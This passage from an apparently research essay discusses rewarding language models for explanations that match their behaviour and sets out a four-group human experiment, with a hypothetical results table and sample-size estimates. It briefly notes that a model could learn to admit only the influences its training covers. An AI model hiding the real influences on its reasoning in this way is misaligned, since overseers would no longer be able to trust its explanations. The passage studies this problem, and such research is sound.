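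Google cites this run to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Hase and Potts do train on the reasoning, but they reward it for matching the model's behaviour, so admitting an influence raises the reward and inventing one lowers it. This seems much safer than penalising admissions. A model could still learn to admit only the kinds of influence that the training covers, and the poor results for hints against an answer are consistent with this.

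### The missing human experiment

To find out whether such training helps people, researchers would have to test the same model before and after the training. Each participant would see a question and the model's answer, then predict the model's answer to a related question. Researchers would need four groups of participants to test each version of the model both with and without its explanations.

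The groups without explanations are essential because training changes a model's answers as well as its explanations. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Version of the model | Correct predictions without explanations | Correct predictions with explanations | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 64% | +2 points |
| After training | 68% | 73% | +5 points |

People with explanations improved by 9 points, from 64% to 73%, but people without them also improved by 6 points, because the trained model's answers were easier to predict. Only the remaining 3 points, the increase in uplift, came from better explanations. Hase and Potts needed the same comparison to find that some of their gains came from changed answers.

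Researchers should choose the related questions in advance and use the same ones for both versions, since questions written to suit one version's explanations would favour that version. The set should include questions that the explanations don't settle, so that vague explanations gain no advantage. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the model's answer should change in about half of the cases. Researchers should not tell participants to follow the explanations, because the experiment is partly meant to find out whether they do.

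Recording participants' confidence would also be useful, because training could make people overconfident if the model learned to make claims as specific and unreliable as those in *Would this change your answer?* A separate task in which participants accept or reject the model's answers would show whether the training also affected their decisions.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point increase in uplift, researchers would need about 8,000 predictions in each group if all the predictions were independent, and more in practice. At 40 predictions per person, 8,000 predictions would require 200 people in each group and 800 in total. Detecting a 6-point increase would require a quarter as many. The training with hints would be a sensible place to start, because its effect on simulators was large and because a sentence stating that the model deferred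 to the user is easy for anyone to understand.

A positive result would show that the training helped people, but not that consistency was the reason, since training might also make explanations clearer or more accurate. To test this, researchers could measure each explanation's simulation precision before and after training. If consistency was responsible, people's predictions should improve most in the cases where precision rose most, even among explanations of similar length and accuracy.
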